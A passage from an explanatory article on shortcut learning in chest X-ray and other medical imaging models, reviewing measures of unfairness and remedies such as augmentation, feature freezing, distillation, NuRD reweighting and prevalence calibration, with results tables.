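The team measured unfairness by calculating how the odds of a positive diagnosis changed with age, separately for patients with and without the disease. A fair model would show no change in either group. They repeated the experiment after discarding some images to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with more age information were less fair.

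| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age information and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

Across networks trained on different datasets, the amount of age information was a poor guide to unfairness. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the odds of a positive diagnosis changed by an average of 47% per decade of age in those trained on the biased data, but by only 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data.

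Brown and colleagues also found a link between race information and unfairness in models that detect cardiomegaly on CheXpert images, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the altered models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate. In a model for skin conditions, accuracy for acne varied greatly with age, but the correlation with age information was not significant (p = 0.07). Acne may simply be harder for the model to recognise in older patients.

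The test needs a record of the attribute for every patient, so it could also apply to scanners or hospitals, but not to a cue that nobody has recorded. It shows whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is. Removing an attribute from a model's features can also be difficult. The paper on *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging models, cites evidence that traces of the attribute can remain after developers try to subtract it.

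### Distorting the images

General augmentation is the least demanding remedy because it requires no labels for the cue. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly distorted MIMIC-CXR images to make demographic features harder to learn. They rotated images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them by up to 45, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size, and applied a fisheye effect centered on a random point.

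Training on distorted images reduced the differences in error rate between racial groups by 5%, between age groups by 14% and between the sexes by 22%. The models' features also contained less demographic information. Brown and colleagues' results show why this is weak evidence by itself, but the smaller differences in error rate suggest a real benefit. However, more varied training images could have helped the groups with the highest error rates for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

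The small effect for race is unsurprising if much of the racial information lies in brightness and texture. Rotating or stretching an X-ray changes the shape of the body but largely preserves the image's brightness levels. Developers could alter brightness and texture too, but Dack and Dai's experiment suggests that many cues to the image's source would remain.

The method can also help when a hospital can't retrain its model. Wang and colleagues made twelve distorted copies of each test image and averaged the model's predictions on the copies.

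### Borrowing features from another disease

Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by limiting what a network could learn from biased data. They wanted to detect heart failure, but in their training set every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and everyone else was younger. They first trained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then trained it to detect pneumonia in their own patients, among whom age and pneumonia were unrelated. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on the biased data to detect heart failure.

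The last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. If those features represent fluid in the lungs well but carry little information about age, the layer can't easily learn the shortcut. The team repeated the experiment with other attributes in place of age and tested every model on 111 patients among whom none of the attributes predicted heart failure. The table shows AUROCs for heart failure.

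| Attribute linked to heart failure in training | No earlier training on X-rays, all layers trained | Public X-rays first, all layers trained | Public X-rays first, last layer trained | Public X-rays and pneumonia first, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| High BMI | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
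| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

For age, the full method raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. But some of the improvement probably came from better features learned from hundreds of thousands of public images. The pacemaker results suggest this, because the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.86 even though linking pacemakers to heart failure had done no measurable harm. Freezing the features helped most for age and BMI, and the pneumonia step added nothing for race.

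Part of the shortcut also remained. When the training data linked sex to heart failure, the final model's output predicted a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.92 with ordinary training. It predicted heart failure itself with an AUROC of 0.73.

The team also tested a diffuse cue by blurring the images of patients with and without heart failure by slightly different amounts. When the difference was easy to detect, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.53 and the full method gave 0.69. Training on data where blur did not predict the disease gave 0.82, so the method recovered only about half of the lost performance.

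A developer needs a related disease that the suspected cue does not predict. The method still worked when blur was weakly linked to pneumonia, but a strong link removed most of the benefit for the easier cues. A disease unrelated to the cue may be hard to find in public data. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, age was significantly correlated with every disease label except pneumothorax. Freezing the encoder does not prevent shortcut learning if the encoder already represents the cue well. Fel and colleagues trained only the last layer of their pneumothorax model, and it still learned to rely on drains.

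### Learning from a small unbiased sample

Boland and colleagues, who added squares and noise to X-rays, also used these cues to test a remedy called knowledge distillation. They train one network, the teacher, on a small set of images in which the cue does not predict the disease. A second network, the student, then trains on the full biased dataset, learning to match both the labels and the teacher's predictions.

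The student has to match the teacher at several layers, not only in its final output. The team attaches a small classifier to each chosen layer of both networks, so that each of these layers produces a probability of disease. The loss includes the difference between the two networks' probabilities for each image. If an early layer of the student becomes very confident because of scanner noise, the teacher's corresponding layer will usually be less confident, and the loss rises. The method suits cues inside the lungs because it does not depend on where the cues are.

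Boland and colleagues report that matching the student's intermediate layers to the teacher's worked better than matching only the final output. In many of their experiments, the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data, including on images from other sources. A teacher trained on the medical task also worked better than one trained only on everyday photographs. The teacher can be smaller than the student, which is useful because a large network would overfit a small sample.

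The developer doesn't need to label the cue in the full dataset but does need to know that it is harmless in the teacher's sample. This was easy in the experiments because the team had added the cues itself. In a real hospital, a sample balanced for chest drains could still contain a link between disease and scanner, and the teacher would then pass that shortcut on to the student.

### Using the border to correct for the hospital

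The border of an X-ray can help counter a hospital shortcut that also affects the lung area of the image. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a method called nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), where "nuisance" means a misleading cue. They assume that the border contains traces of the hospital but no signs of pneumonia.

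They first train a network to predict pneumonia from the border alone. They then give every training image a weight:

weight = P(label) / P(label | border)

Suppose half of all images show pneumonia, but 90% of the images with one hospital's border style do. Among 1,000 images with this border, the 900 with pneumonia each get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the 100 healthy ones each get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both groups now have a total weight of 500, so the border no longer predicts pneumonia. If the border reliably identifies the hospital, the hospital's noise pattern inside the lungs no longer predicts pneumonia either.

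Weighting doesn't remove features that mix the disease with the hospital, such as a patch of lung whose brightness depends on both. NuRD therefore adds a second penalty when it trains the final classifier on the weighted images. Another network estimates how much the classifier's internal features, together with the label, reveal about the border, and the penalty discourages features that reveal a lot. The finished classifier needs only an ordinary X-ray, without a separate copy of the border.

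To test NuRD, Puli and colleagues built a training set in which 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones came from CheXpert, then reversed these proportions in the test set. Both sets had equal numbers of diseased and healthy images. They also tried a second version of NuRD that generates new images instead of weighting real ones.

| Method | Accuracy, same hospital link as in training | Accuracy, reversed link |
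|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89% | 37% |
| NuRD, weighted images | 75% | 61% |
| NuRD, generated images | 70% | 41% |

Guessing would give 50%, so when the link was reversed, standard training did worse than guessing and weighted NuRD did somewhat better. If accuracy depends only on whether an image fits the training pattern, these figures imply that standard training correctly classified about 95% of images that fit the pattern and 30% of those that did not. For weighted NuRD, the figures are about 77% and 59%, so it greatly reduced the dependence on the hospital but did not remove it.

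The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, which must have hidden many signs of pneumonia and probably limited both methods. The test images also came from the same two sources as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how NuRD would perform at a third hospital.

The developer does not need to label the cue, but has to choose a region that reveals it and contains no signs of the disease. The four-pixel border covers 44% of such a small image, so it may include some lung in tightly framed X-rays. A border also gives little information about a drain that crosses the lung, unless some of the tube is visible within the border.

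### Correcting for drains after training

Kina and Petersen's method applies to a cue that the developer can record for every patient. In their study of prevalence calibration, they argue that a model trained on biased data learns a different starting probability for each group. Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a pneumothorax in the training data. The model then starts from a probability of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and 0.25 for a patient without one, before it uses any signs of the disease.

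The remedy converts each score r from its own group's disease rate, π, to a common rate. For a common rate of 50%, the formula is:

new score = (r/π) / [r/π + (1 − r)/(1 − π)]

If two patients both score 0.5 but only one has a drain, their new scores differ. For the patient with the drain, the rest of the image has lowered the estimate from 0.75, and the new score is 0.25. For the patient without one, it has raised the estimate from 0.25, and the new score is 0.75. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a calibration curve to each group's validation images, weighting diseased and healthy patients equally.

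The improvement described earlier, from an AUROC of 0.23 to 0.73, was for a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert and tested on data in which only the healthy patients had drains. When only the patients with a pneumothorax had drains, correction lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73. The corrected model was therefore about equally accurate in both tests, as it should be if the original high score had come mostly from drains.

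The same correction was too strong for two large pretrained encoders. With one, MedSigLIP, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 when drains were misleading but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 when they were helpful. The corrected model therefore seems to have given higher scores to patients without drains. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 images and most of the CheXpert drain labels came from an automatic detector.

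Kina and Petersen also propose a version that works during training, penalising differences in average score between patients with and without drains, separately for those with and without a pneumothorax. This version needs drain labels only for training, while the correction after training also needs the drain status of every new patient. A hospital will normally know whether a patient has a drain, but it may not know about subtler cues, such as a change in a scanner's image processing.

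Correcting the scores after training also has a more basic limit. The calibration curve preserves the order of patients within each group, so it can't help the model tell which patients without a drain have a pneumothorax. It can rank a patient with an untreated pneumothorax above someone with a drain and no pneumothorax, but it can't detect the thin line at the edge of the lung if the model missed it.
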